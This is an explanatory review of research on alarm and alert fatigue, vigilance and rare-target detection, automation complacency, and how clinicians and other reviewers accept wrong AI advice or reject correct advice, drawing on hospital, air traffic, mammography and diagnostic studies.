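Most of the 2.5 million alarms made no sound. About 2.2 million were text messages on a screen, such as a note that the heart signal was noisy. The 381,560 audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. The silent messages may still take up attention, since nurses see them and have to decide whether they matter.

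Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for six serious heart rhythm problems against the recorded heart signals, blood pressure and other data, and found that 88.8% were false. This is strong evidence about those six types of alarm on one manufacturer's monitors in 2013. But the checked alarms were only about 0.5% of the 2.5 million in the full count, so the result doesn't show that 89% of all the alarms were false.

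Many of the true alarms needed no treatment either. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to warrant treatment. A nurse might reasonably regard those alarms, about 156 in all, as interruptions, even though an engineer would count them as correct.

Articles on alarm fatigue often state that 72% to 99% of hospital alarms are false. The number circulates in several versions, which count different things:

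- Lewandowska, Weisbrot and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, give 85% to 99%, but for alarms that are false or clinically insignificant.
- *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* gives 86% to 99.5% and calls them all false.
- *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units* gives 72% for alerts in critical care units, again as false alarms.

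All three took their figures from earlier studies. The top of the range makes sense only if it includes technically correct alarms that needed no response. Dropping the words "or clinically insignificant" turns a statement about usefulness into one about accuracy. The difference matters because a better sensor can prevent false readings but not correct alarms about a two-second drop in oxygen.

*Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* counted 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of which lasted 30 seconds or less. Many of these short alarms probably needed no action, but their duration alone doesn't show that the readings were wrong.

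### How nurses respond

To study how nurses respond to alarms, Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017) put cameras in the private rooms of ten infants in a Dutch neonatal intensive care unit (*The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*). In 2,369 hours, the equipment produced 5,967 critical alarms, the most serious category, and the cameras captured 5,451 of them. Nurses also received every critical alarm on a handheld device.

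A nurse was typically already in the room for about a third of the alarms. When no nurse was there, one entered within 90 seconds only 26% of the time, and those who came took a median of 55 seconds to arrive.

The 26% may make alarm fatigue look more severe than it was. When no nurse was in the room, the typical low-oxygen alarm lasted 10 seconds and the typical slow-heart-rate alarm lasted 6, so most had stopped before anyone could have arrived. Nurses could also check the infant's readings on their handheld devices, at the central station or on a monitor in another room. The cameras recorded only whether someone walked in, so a nurse who checked the readings elsewhere and saw the infant recover was counted as not responding.

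The pattern of responses also suggests that nurses were choosing which alarms to answer. The odds of a response were 47% higher for a slow heart rate than for low oxygen, and about two-thirds lower for ventilator alarms. The odds rose by 15% for every additional 20 seconds an alarm lasted. Nurses responded more to infants with acute problems such as sepsis and less to those with chronic lung disease, whose oxygen alarms often need no action.

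Rational discounting of alarms, or expectations learned from each infant's earlier alarms, would explain such differences between patients more easily than desensitisation to the sound. In a questionnaire, most of the unit's nurses regarded critical alarms as clinically relevant and did not feel they received too many to handle. The study covered experienced nurses in one well-equipped unit and did not check whether any of the unanswered alarms needed treatment.

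Bonafide and colleagues examined the effect of exposure more directly in an American children's hospital. They found that nurses took longer to respond to alarms after more exposure to non-actionable ones, according to *Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care* (Likos and Tanrıkulu, 2026). Alarm fatigue predicts this result, which comes from observed behaviour rather than a questionnaire. But the researchers did not control how many alarms each nurse received. A shift with unstable patients could produce more alarms and leave nurses less time to answer them, so the study can't by itself separate learned distrust from workload.

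*Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* (Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues, 2018) controlled the number of alarms in a simulation. Thirty nurses and nursing assistants looked after three mannequins, one of them on a monitor, while making phone calls, entering test results and giving medicine. Half faced 18 alarms under the default settings, and half faced 11 under settings adjusted to the patient. The default group addressed 68.9% of its alarms, and the adjusted group addressed 86.7%. The default group also reported a higher workload and made more errors with the alarms it addressed.

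This appears to support the workload explanation, but the percentages are not comparable because the two groups faced different mixes of alarms. Both groups had the same eight alarms that needed action. The default group also had ten others, while the adjusted group had only three because the new settings had removed seven non-actionable alarms. The default group addressed more alarms, about 12.4 per person compared with 9.5. They could have dealt with all eight important ones and skipped some of the rest, which would be good practice. The published averages don't include the response rate for actionable alarms, which would show whether false alarms lead to missed events.

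### Repeated drug alerts and reminders

Electronic health records interrupt doctors with pop-up warnings about prescriptions and reminders about vaccines or tests. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York to compare two explanations for alert fatigue. The first is overload, which predicts that clinicians will accept fewer alerts when they have more work, more complex work or more uninformative alerts. The second is desensitisation, which predicts that they will accept a new alert often at first and then less and less.

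The records covered about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept alerts, which is evidence against workload as the reason for low acceptance. But the acceptance rate fell by 30% with each additional reminder per visit. It also fell by 10% for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. About a quarter of the typical clinician's reminders were repeats.

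Ancker and colleagues used repeated alerts as a proxy for uninformative ones because nobody could judge more than a million alerts by hand. But clinicians who decline more reminders may receive more repeats as a result, because a declined vaccine reminder, for example, can appear again at the next visit. Unanswered reminders could also accumulate within a visit. The 30% and 10% figures therefore describe how clinicians differed and don't predict what would happen if a clinic removed one reminder.

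The evidence against desensitisation comes from six new reminders that 46 clinicians received. Acceptance did not peak early and then decline, as desensitisation would have led one to expect. Six reminders is a small sample, and a pop-up that a doctor has to close is different from a background sound. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. That decline could reflect desensitisation, but doctors may also have run out of suitable patients they had not yet considered.

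Some results don't fit a simple account of overload. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted more reminders. Nurse practitioners were about four times as likely as doctors to accept a drug warning, after adjustment for other factors. But clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug warnings overall, so that comparison is based on very few accepted warnings.

Ignoring an alert also doesn't prove that a reviewer is fatigued. In a hospital interview study, *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some clinicians reported less fatigue from alerts they considered useless. One explained that "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". That clinician might override nearly every alert and still score low on a fatigue questionnaire. Missing a real alert would be just as dangerous for the patient whether or not the clinician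 was fatigued.

### Air traffic controllers

Air traffic control provides the best field evidence against a general cry-wolf effect. Conflict alert software warns controllers when it predicts a loss of separation, meaning that two aircraft will come closer together than the rules allow. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar tracks around 497 alerts at five American facilities. They recorded whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed course, how long this took, and whether a loss of separation followed.

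Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. The study found no evidence that controllers responded more slowly or less often to true alerts at the facilities with the most false ones, as would be expected if false alerts had taught them to ignore the system. Those facilities did not have more losses of separation either.

The researchers measured what professionals did while handling real aircraft instead of asking how they felt, which makes the result more relevant to working practice than a joystick experiment with students. But they compared only five facilities, with about 260 true alerts in total, so they could have missed a modest delay. The facilities may also have differed in traffic, training or staffing.

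The most likely reason for the result is that controllers didn't need the alert. They watch the aircraft on radar all the time, and the tracks show that they often acted before the alert sounded, so distrust of the alert couldn't have delayed those responses. A false alert also takes little of their attention, since it only requires a glance at a screen already in view.

How far this applies to other reviewers depends on whether they also see cases the software hasn't flagged. A nurse at the bedside or a radiologist who reads every scan can notice an event without the software. The reviewer in the worked example sees only flagged cases, so the study offers little reassurance about that reviewer.

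In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness*, Diack, Blundell and Li (2024) studied a West African control system whose conflict alerts were almost always false. They examined 315 alerts from an 11-month period, and experts judged 313 of them false. Of 26 controllers surveyed, 19 said that false alerts increased their workload and 10 said that the alerts reduced their awareness of the traffic. The two true alerts are too few to show whether controllers had become slower to respond, and a survey can't show it either.

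### Has alarm fatigue harmed patients?

In 2010, a patient at an American hospital died after a cardiac arrest that followed several low-heart-rate alarms. Drew and colleagues report that nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. This case fits sensory desensitisation best of the four explanations, since staff who had heard the alarms and decided to wait would probably have remembered doing so. But staff under investigation after a death may not remember accurately or speak freely.

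Shanmugham and colleagues mention a larger count, 566 alarm-related deaths reported by the US Food and Drug Administration, but it includes other kinds of failure besides alarm fatigue. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) describes one patient who died after staff turned off the alarms following an operation and did not turn them back on, and another who died of low oxygen while the monitoring equipment was off. No nurse ignored a sounding alarm in either case. Someone may have switched the equipment off because they were tired of false alarms, or may have forgotten to turn it on.

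Bråberg and colleagues reviewed 13 articles on how alarms affect intensive care nurses and included them regardless of quality. Their evidence on patient safety consists largely of incident reports and nurses' own accounts. In one source, 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. This shows that the behaviour is common, but not how many of those alarms signalled real events or what happened to the patients.

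Studies of newer technology have a similar gap. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found that 30 of 48 studies of alerting reported mainly negative effects. These were most often extra work, interruptions and mental burden, which matter but aren't the same as missed events. Some studies also linked frequent alerts to weaker responses.

Likos and Tanrıkulu surveyed 175 nurses in neonatal and paediatric intensive care at two Turkish hospitals about alarm fatigue and missed care. Nurses with higher alarm fatigue scores gave more weight to staff shortages, equipment shortages and poor communication as reasons for missed care. The correlations were weak, between 0.21 and 0.27, so fatigue scores accounted for only about 4% to 7% of the variation in those answers.

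Alarm fatigue was correlated with the reasons nurses gave for missing care, not with how often they missed it, although the paper sometimes describes this as a link between alarm fatigue and missed care. "Missed care" also includes tasks such as helping a child to walk, and is not a count of unanswered alarms or undetected emergencies. Because nurses answered all the questions at one time, poor staffing on a ward could have caused both the fatigue and the reasons they gave. The survey is weak evidence either way about whether alarm fatigue harms patients.

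*Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* points out that researchers have no agreed way to measure alarm fatigue. A questionnaire score, a slow response and an overridden alert can each have a different cause, and a hospital could improve one without changing the others.

Some patients have very likely died because staff did not notice or did not believe an alarm. No one knows how often this happens or how much of it is due to earlier false alarms. To find out, researchers could randomly assign wards to alarm settings that produce the same true alarms but different numbers of false ones, then count how many patients with real events received treatment in time. Because real events are rare, the trial would need a great many wards. Researchers would also have to verify that the quieter settings had not silenced alarms for any real events. Otherwise, they could not separate the benefit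 of fewer false alarms from the harm of a less sensitive detector.

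## Why are rare events missed when the AI stays silent?

Some reviewers work with a system that rarely raises an alarm and is usually right, and they have to catch the rare event it doesn't flag. Examples are a nurse at a central monitoring station and a radiologist reading a scan on which the software has marked nothing. Experiments since the 1940s suggest three reasons people miss such events: they get worse at detecting them the longer they watch, they miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and they check a dependable system less often.

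### Time on watch

In the Second World War, British airborne radar operators hunting for German submarines missed more signals as a flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked for research into the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth devised the Clock Test, published in 1948. People watched a pointer that moved round a blank dial in equal steps, one each second, and reported the rare occasions when it skipped a step. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session.

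Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. A half-hour break fully restored performance, and a telephone message an hour into the session urging the person to try harder improved it sharply. Warning people to be on high alert at a certain point had no effect, according to Shalev in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*.

Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about what declines. That year, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that watchers can still tell signals from background as well as before (their d' is unchanged) but demand more evidence before they report one. Jane Mackworth and Taylor, also in 1963, found that d' itself fell. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces the debate from there. In the studies Parasuraman reviewed in 1979, d' fell only when stimuli came quickly and the watcher had to compare each one with a remembered standard,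 which seemed to reconcile the two results. But in 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions and found that d' fell in most of them, including many that lacked this combination.

Thomson and colleagues later argued that much of this fall is an artefact of how few false alarms watchers make. Suppose a watcher catches 90% of signals early on and 80% later, and makes no false alarms on 200 harmless cases in either period. The analyst has to assume a small false alarm rate and uses the same one for both periods, so d' appears to fall by z(0.90) − z(0.80), or 0.44. If the watcher had only become stricter, her true false alarm rate would have dropped too, say from 0.1% to 0.02%, but 200 cases are far too few to show the drop.

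Thomson and colleagues tested the idea by adding harmless items that closely resembled the targets, which drew enough false alarms to measure. When they compared only targets and lookalikes, people had become less willing to report a target, but their ability to tell the two apart (d') had not fallen. Klein and Feltmate accept that such artefacts occur but think it unwarranted to conclude that d' never falls.

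A watcher may also miss events because they have stopped looking. Someone who is daydreaming reports neither signals nor false alarms, so in the totals their lapses are hard to tell from a stricter criterion combined with a lower d'. Klein and Feltmate describe a large data set in which the evidence supported a fall in d' until researchers allowed for lapses, and then it supported lapses instead. In a monitoring room, better information about how often events occur might correct a criterion that is too strict, but it won't help someone who isn't looking at the screen.

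Most of these experiments used signals that lasted only a moment. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when the signal stays in view. The vigilance decrement therefore applies more to a nurse watching live heart traces than to a content reviewer, whose cases stay open until the reviewer decides.

### Searching for something rare

Reviewers miss a larger share of events when events are rare, even if they can look for as long as they like. This is called the prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools among other objects on a noisy background. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

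*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers demanded much more evidence before reporting one (a very large standardised effect of 1.8), but their d' did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report bigger effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

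The averages in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* follow this pattern. The hit rate, corrected for false alarms, was 58% when half of the trials contained a target and 40% when a tenth did. False alarms also fell, from 2% to 0.4%. These rates give a d' of about 2.3 when targets were common and 2.4 when they were rare. The searchers could recognise rare targets about as well as common ones but were less willing to report them.

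People also stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), many of the misses at low prevalence were hasty responses that searchers could correct if given the chance. Review software that closes a case after a single click removes that chance. Letting reviewers correct themselves probably won't fully solve the problem, though, because *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the tendency to miss rare targets as resistant to most later attempts to reduce it.

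Professionals miss rare events too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe had mammographers read the same set of cancers in clinical practice, where cancer is rare, and in a test with many cancers. The mammographers missed 30% of the cancers in practice and 12% in the test, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, because clinics differ from tests in other ways, such as interruptions and the knowledge of being scored. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in how far their criterion shifted.

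An event can also belong to a rare type within a more common category. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from an airport-screening game. Players found 92% of the prohibited items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The rarest items were different objects from the common ones, and players had less practice with them, so expectation may explain only part of the difference. Hospital and platform reviewers also get the least practice with the rarest kinds of event.

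### Automation that seldom fails

In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the founding experiment on automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a dependable system too little. People watched an automated system for failures while doing other flight tasks. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, those with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting failures. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and the difference between the two groups disappeared.

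Later researchers recorded where people looked. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) had 39 student pilots fly a simulated drone, search the ground for targets and watch gauges for system failures. Pilots with no alerts spent 13% of their viewing time on the gauges. Those with perfect alerts spent 5.7%, which was sensible because their alerts never missed a failure.

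A third group of pilots had alerts that missed three of the ten failures, and the researchers had told them to expect misses. They spent 18.6% of their time looking at the gauges, more than pilots with no alerts. But while inspecting a target, they detected 58% of failures, compared with 92% for pilots without alerts. These percentages are imprecise because the groups were small and there were few failures, but they suggest that telling people a system misses things may not be enough to make them catch what it misses.

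### How often should a person check?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that experiments like the one from 1993 don't demonstrate complacency. A person with several tasks has to divide her attention, and she should rarely check a system that rarely fails. Even if she divides her attention perfectly, she will miss failures that happen while she is looking elsewhere. To call her complacent, a researcher needs a standard for how often she should check and evidence that she checked less often than that.

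A simple model shows what such a norm involves. Suppose failures begin at random, λ (lambda) of them per hour, and each does damage until somebody looks. If a check costs c and each hour of unnoticed failure costs L, then someone who checks every T hours pays, on average:

cost per hour = c / T + λ × L × T / 2

The second term contains T / 2 because a failure goes unnoticed for half an interval on average. The cheapest interval is:

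T = √(2c / (λ × L))

Suppose a check takes one minute of work, the system fails once every 100 hours, and each hour of unnoticed failure does as much damage as losing 200 minutes of work. The best interval between checks is then one hour, and the average failure goes unnoticed for 30 minutes. If a better system fails only once every 10,000 hours, the best interval is ten hours, and the average failure goes unnoticed for five hours. The person checking now takes ten times as long to catch a failure, but she is checking as often as she should, and the average damage per hour has fallen by 90%.

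The 1993 results fit this account reasonably well. People could see the failures when they had nothing else to do, so they probably missed them in the busier condition because they were attending to other tasks. A system whose reliability keeps changing may also be worth watching more closely. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) cites a similar argument by Wickens and Dixon, that operators know a tool is imperfect and choose to depend on it so that they can concentrate on other work.

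*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice doesn't remove it. But these findings don't show that people are complacent rather than dividing their attention sensibly, because experts who divide their attention sensibly would also miss failures and would have no reason to change with practice.

Reviewers rarely know how often the system fails. A reviewer who has checked 100 unflagged cases and found no events can, by the rule of three, rule out only a rate above about 3%. In the worked example the rate is 0.02%, so she can't tell from her own checks whether the system misses 20 events a year or 200. She may check too rarely because she hasn't seen it fail yet.

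The person who does the checking is also usually not the person harmed by a miss. Each extra check takes a busy nurse a few minutes, while an undetected deterioration harms the patient, so she may check as often as her workload justifies and still too seldom for the patient's good. Moray and Inagaki are right that a missed failure doesn't prove anyone careless, since even ideal monitors will miss some. This is a reason for the hospital to set the rate of checking itself and give staff time for it.

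### When silence counts as evidence

Checking more often won't help a reviewer who looks at a case but takes the lack of a flag as a sign that it is harmless. Alberdi and colleagues studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Its designers meant the marks only as reminders of where to look, and radiologists were not supposed to treat an unmarked area as safe. The software reduced errors by some readers on some cases but increased errors by others, even though readers reported mistrusting it.

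One proposed mechanism is that reviewers require more evidence to act when the AI stays silent. A radiologist working alone might recall a woman because of a moderately suspicious area. With the software, the radiologist waits to see whether it marks the same area and, when it doesn't, decides against the recall. This can happen even if the radiologist is still searching for suspicious areas and doesn't trust the software much in general.

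Despite their number, recent studies of AI aids provide limited evidence about what reviewers miss when the AI stays silent. The Turkish study of collapsed lungs couldn't test this because the AI was never wrong. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that safety engineers who start from a list of hazards drafted by AI mostly check what is on the list and don't look hard for what is missing. Siddique estimates that checking takes up 60% to 70% of their effort, but no experiment supports this figure.

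The MASAI trial provides better evidence because it took place in ordinary breast screening, where cancer is rare. Interval cancers were no more common with AI. If radiologists had become much less careful when the AI flagged nothing, more of these cancers would probably have appeared. But the total doesn't separate cancers the AI had marked from those it hadn't. A radiologist also still looked at every mammogram, whereas many organisations use AI so that nobody has to look at the unflagged cases.

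### What filtering does to the base rate

AI triage splits cases into two groups with very different base rates. In the worked example, real events make up 0.2% of all cases, 3.5% of flagged cases and 0.02% of unflagged cases.

The higher rate should make reviewers of the flagged cases more willing to confirm an event, so they would dismiss fewer real events but confirm more harmless ones. But 3.5% is still rare. Most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues analysed had targets in 2% to 5% of trials, so reviewing flags is also a search in which people miss a lot. Seeded cases raise the rate a little, but only in the pile they are added to.

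Anyone who reads the unflagged cases faces events that are rarer than the rarest items in the airport game. Under the bell-curve model, the best criterion depends on the odds that a case is real. When those odds fall, it should become stricter by:

shift in criterion = ln(old odds / new odds) / d'

Suppose a reviewer who reads every case without AI catches 85% of real events and wrongly confirms 2% of harmless cases, which gives a d' of about 3.1. If she then reads only the unflagged cases, where the odds of a real event are 9.5 times lower, her criterion should become stricter by about 0.73 standard deviations, and she would catch 62% of the real events she reads. Of 20 real events that the AI missed, she would miss seven or eight, compared with three at her old criterion.

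Her skill is unchanged, and she is responding correctly to the new odds. She catches fewer events, but she also raises about 260 false alarms among the unflagged cases instead of about 1,900. An organisation that counts on her to catch the AI's misses at her usual rate of 85% is expecting too much. Even 62% may be optimistic, because the events that the AI misses could also be the hardest for a person to recognise.

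### What laboratory studies understate

The tool searches and the mammographers' results both suggest that a study in which half of the cases are real events will usually understate how often reviewers miss events at work. The size of the gap in a particular workplace is harder to predict. Caruso and colleagues found a significantly larger shift in criterion when searchers learned after every trial whether they had been right. Each confirmation that nothing was there presumably strengthened their expectation of finding nothing on the next trial. A content reviewer or radiologist seldom gets such immediate feedback, so experiments that provide it may exaggerate the prevalence effect.

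As real examples become rarer, people who sort ambiguous cases one at a time without feedback sometimes shift in the other direction and widen their idea of what counts as an example. A moderator who rarely sees a credible threat might start to treat angry jokes as threats. Researchers have found this mainly in classification tasks and not reliably in visual search, so it may apply more to judging conversations than to reading scans.

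A study's base rate also affects its estimate of how much AI helps. If unaided reviewers miss 30% of events in practice but only 7% in a laboratory, correct flags can prevent more misses in practice, so the laboratory study will understate their value. But reviewers who expect almost no events among the unflagged cases are also less likely to catch those the AI misses, and the study will understate that harm too.

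## How often do reviewers accept wrong AI advice?

When an AI gives an explicit verdict, the reviewer can accept a wrong verdict or reject a right one. Estimates of how often people accept wrong verdicts vary widely. In one experiment, most of the radiologists' ratings were wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. In another, dermatologists who started with the right answer abandoned it after wrong AI advice only about one time in seven. But dermatologists in that experiment also ignored nine in ten of the correct suggestions that would have fixed a mistake.

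### Wrong advice on mammograms

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the AI was simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives the results by experience:

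| Radiologists | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare correct advice with wrong advice, not with no advice. The radiologists would have misjudged some of the mammograms without advice, and the correct suggestions probably raised the scores in the middle column. Also, a wrong category does not always mean a missed cancer.

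For several reasons, the effect may not be the same size in a clinic. Sánchez points out that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use. A high error rate increases the total number of mistakes, but it is less clear how it affects the way radiologists respond to any one wrong suggestion. If frequent errors made the radiologists suspicious, radiologists using a good system might accept an even larger share of its rare errors.

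The ten correct cases also gave the radiologists some reason to overestimate the system, because one that is wrong 30% of the time would get ten in a row right only about once in 35 attempts. In a hospital, trust depends on months of use, colleagues' opinions and the supplier's claims, so it may be higher or lower than in the study.

Because the AI was simulated, the researchers could also choose which images it got wrong. A real system might make mistakes on the images that radiologists find hardest, or make absurd ones that anyone would notice. And a careless rating in the experiment couldn't harm a patient. The study is good evidence that AI can mislead even experts, but a poor basis for estimating how often that happens in screening.

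The radiologists might have deferred to a colleague just as much. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert.

In a smaller study, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them, according to Sánchez. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, and the estimate is rough because there were only ten readers. But the baseline was unaided reading, so the fall can't be explained by the loss of good advice.

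### Wrong advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on using AI and judging its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual references. For half of the doctors, the recommendations for three of the six cases contained deliberate errors.

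Doctors with error-free recommendations got the leading diagnosis right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for doctors whose recommendations included errors. Their overall diagnostic reasoning scores were 84.9% and 73.3%, respectively. Only half of the second group's cases had wrong advice. If both groups did equally well on the other half, the overall gap of 14 percentage points in leading diagnoses implies a gap of about 29 points on the cases with wrong advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably even larger.

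This trial had no group working without AI either, so the 29 points combine the loss of good advice with the influence of bad advice. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial also can't show whether the course helped.

The simulated consultations by Cusacovich and colleagues separate these effects better, because the diagnostic assistant also ran in the unassisted consultations, with its suggestions hidden from the doctors. Doctors' diagnoses matched the assistant's wrong suggestions about 17 percentage points more often when the doctors could see them, though chance could explain the difference.

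Correct suggestions had about the same influence. In the remaining consultations, where the suggestion was correct, doctors' first diagnosis matched it in 73 of 89 (82%) when they could see it and in 47 of 73 (64%) when they couldn't. If that pattern is real, the doctors weren't distinguishing good advice from bad, and the assistant helped because it was right more often than wrong. After adjustment, doctors included the correct diagnosis in their top three in 74.6% of consultations when they could see the suggestions, up from 62.3% when they couldn't.

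### Rejecting correct advice

In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to judge 24 images of skin lesions. The dermatologists rated each lesion on a slider from "definitely benign" to "definitely malign", saw the AI's rating, and could then move the slider. The researchers made the AI wrong on five randomly chosen images and told the dermatologists it was 80% accurate.

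| First answer | AI's advice | Cases | Switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1,384 | 139 (10%) |
| Right | Wrong | 569 | 82 (14%) |

The dermatologists' accuracy rose by only one percentage point, from about 64% to 65%. It would have been 79% if they had followed the AI every time. They kept a wrong answer despite correct advice 1,245 times, about 15 times as often as they gave up a right answer because of wrong advice.

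The dermatologists switched more often after wrong advice than after right advice, which may be partly because the scoring counted any rating near the middle of the slider as wrong. A dermatologist who had barely chosen the right side and then became slightly less sure counted as switching from right to wrong, but one who had been confidently wrong had to move the slider much further to count as corrected. On a finer measure, how far they moved towards the AI's rating, they gave correct advice slightly more weight than incorrect advice.

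The dermatologists may have had sensible reasons to keep their own answers. Someone who believes she is right 90% of the time should not normally defer to a system that is right 80% of the time. The dermatologists saw which AI ratings were correct only after finishing all 24 images, so they couldn't learn during the task that the AI was doing better than they were.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that may be another case of under-reliance. Fifty physicians worked through written cases with their usual resources, and half of them could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%, according to Sánchez. The physicians may have dismissed good answers or never received them because they asked poor questions, but the trial didn't measure which.

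In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed the decisions more directly in a quiz tournament with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems. Each team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AI teammates with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. They found that teams failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9% of opportunities and abandoned a right answer for a wrong AI one in 1.7%. The first rate rose to 64.5% when one of the AIs agreed with the team's wrong first answer.

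Two AI opinions can therefore be worse than one if a reviewer treats any agreement as confirmation. Using the AI's stated confidence to choose between its answer and the team's worked barely better than chance. A quiz has low stakes, but these players had more reason to care about the result than most laboratory volunteers.

Past experience can also lead reviewers to reject correct advice. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a senior radiologist said that many colleagues had had bad experiences with older detection software and might be prejudiced against AI as a result. If a hospital replaces a poor system with a good one, its reviewers may therefore still distrust the new system.

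### Why the results differ so much

How often reviewers accept wrong advice may depend partly on how hard the advice is to check. Sánchez suggests that a radiologist can check a mark on a scan by looking at that spot, whereas checking a written diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that people defer more as advice gets harder to verify. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the dermatologists had no easy way to check the AI's ratings and mostly ignored them.

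Experience protects some reviewers from wrong AI advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 when the AI marked a false aneurysm. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. With so few readers, a couple of unusually good or bad ones could account for the pattern. The very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment also still got most cases wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

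More experienced dermatologists relied somewhat less on the AI than colleagues with five years' experience or less, but their accuracy improved about as much. In the quiz, stronger teams were especially likely to keep a wrong answer when one AI agreed with it.

The studies also differ in when reviewers saw the advice. The dermatologists and quiz teams answered before they saw any, so following the AI meant changing their minds. The Spanish doctors had suggestions on the screen throughout the consultation, which could have influenced both their questions and their conclusions. This may help explain the difference in results, but none of these researchers tested both arrangements with the same reviewers and cases.

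*Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease?* describes an experiment in which seeing correct or incorrect suggestions first made no difference to physicians' later acceptance of advice. The ten correct cases in the mammography experiment may therefore have mattered less than they appear to.

There is less evidence about time pressure, since none of these studies randomly varied how long reviewers had. The doctors in Pakistan were misled despite having more than 12 minutes per case. In the Spanish simulation, consultations averaged 364 seconds with the assistant and 329 without it, so using its advice seems to have taken extra time. Reviewers without that time might skip the advice or accept it unchecked, so both errors could be more common in a busy hospital.

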